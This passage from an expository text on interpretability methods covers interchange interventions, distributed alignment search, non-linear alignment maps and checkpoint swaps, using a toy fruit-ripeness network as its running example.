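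Tanyel and Ayvaz give a more general account of how the swap itself can create an effect. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let g measure how strongly the output responds to each coordinate. To a first approximation, swapping along a unit direction d changes the output by

(g·d)(d·Δ).

Over a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to g·Δ, the effect of copying the whole activation. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign. In the three-unit network, the diagonal has an effect of 4 and the other diagonal, (1, −1, 0)/√2, has an effect of −4, so copying both of the first two units in full does not change the output.

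A search that rewards larger effects tends to select such directions. In six small language models, Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the effect of copying a direction learned by distributed alignment search with the effect of copying the whole activation. The learned direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. They also tested fourteen models at the last activation before the output, where copying the whole activation must reproduce the source's answer. There, the usual training objective produced directions whose median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times that of the whole activation, depending on the model. When they trained from the same starting points but rewarded the correct effect instead of a larger one, the median discrepancy was 3%.

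They therefore recommend copying the whole activation at the same location as a reference, since this involves no learning. A learned direction that has a larger effect than the reference is not stronger evidence for a concept, and one that works where the reference has no effect may be using an idle pathway. This problem mainly arises when a search selects directions for their effects, as in Grant's method. A direction carried by a map fitted to activations is not selected this way, although it can still include an idle pathway by chance.

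### Maps that can match any algorithm

Grant's method and distributed alignment search normally use rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function. They proved that any network can then be matched perfectly to any algorithm for its task, under five assumptions:

1. the possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are;
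2. no two inputs have the same activations at any layer;
3. at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
4. the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables;
5. the network solves the task.

The argument depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. If every photograph has its own activation, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the photograph from its activation and assign it whatever value of "ripe" the algorithm requires. After a swap, the map can produce an activation that makes the network give the predicted answer. The map itself is then carrying out the algorithm's computation, much as a flexible alignment map could compute ripeness from texture and species.

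Experiments have produced such maps. Sutter and colleagues gave language models sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. Their algorithm for the task has one internal variable, the order of the names. With a flexible map, this algorithm perfectly matched language models with random, untrained weights. One model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map achieved near-perfect accuracy at every stage, including before training. A linear map approached a perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

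One reply is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) says that researchers knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly, though there are examples in small recurrent networks. That is a reason to try linear maps first, but a researcher who finds no linear match cannot tell whether the concept is missing or stored non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so even linear maps may learn part of the task themselves.

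Researchers can also test the map on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their flexible map failed. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that it can be learned from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. For the fruit network, a researcher could fit the map on tomatoes and test it on plums, then do the same with an untrained network. If the untrained network does equally well, the result reflects the map's flexibility more than anything the trained network learned about ripeness.

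### When red fruit gets the treatment of ripe fruit

Even a perfectly conducted steering experiment starts in the middle of the network, so it tests the effects of a value but not what produced it. Suppose further training changes only the earlier layers, so that the direction that drives "eat now" responds to redness instead of ripeness. The network now treats red fruit exactly as it once treated ripe fruit. Adding the vector carried over from before this training still produces "eat now", with the same strength and side effects, and no other test of the later layers would detect the change.

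There are thus two separate questions about a carried direction, and each of them can have either answer.

| | Ripeness still sets it off | Redness now sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| **Still drives "eat now"** | Passes both kinds of test | Passes steering, fails on green pears |
| **Now drives "sort by colour"** | Fails steering, passes on green pears | Fails both kinds of test |

The bottom-left cell is the earlier case of a direction that the later layers use in a new way. The results are reversed in the top-right cell, where the concept has changed according to the information criterion but not according to a criterion based only on what the later layers do with the direction.

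Interchange can also test the upstream side, because its values come from real inputs. If the source is a ripe tomato, the swap succeeds whether the direction responds to ripeness or redness. A ripe green pear distinguishes the two, because the answer changes to "eat now" only if the direction still responds to ripeness. A swap experiment that uses only tomatoes and cherries therefore cannot detect cases in the top-right cell, so the choice of source inputs matters as much as the choice of anchor inputs did for similarity scores.

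Swaps between checkpoints can separate the two questions. If we insert the old checkpoint's value into the new checkpoint, we test the new checkpoint's later layers with a value whose origin we have already checked. We can also insert the new checkpoint's value for the green pear into the old checkpoint, whose later layers we know use it to decide what to eat. For a single direction, this second test gives much the same information as reading the carried score for the pear. Grant reports only the worse of the two transfer results, which is a cautious summary of overall similarity. A researcher looking for a replaced concept should report both, with separate results for the disagreement inputs, because the average over ordinary fruit can be perfect for either transfer.
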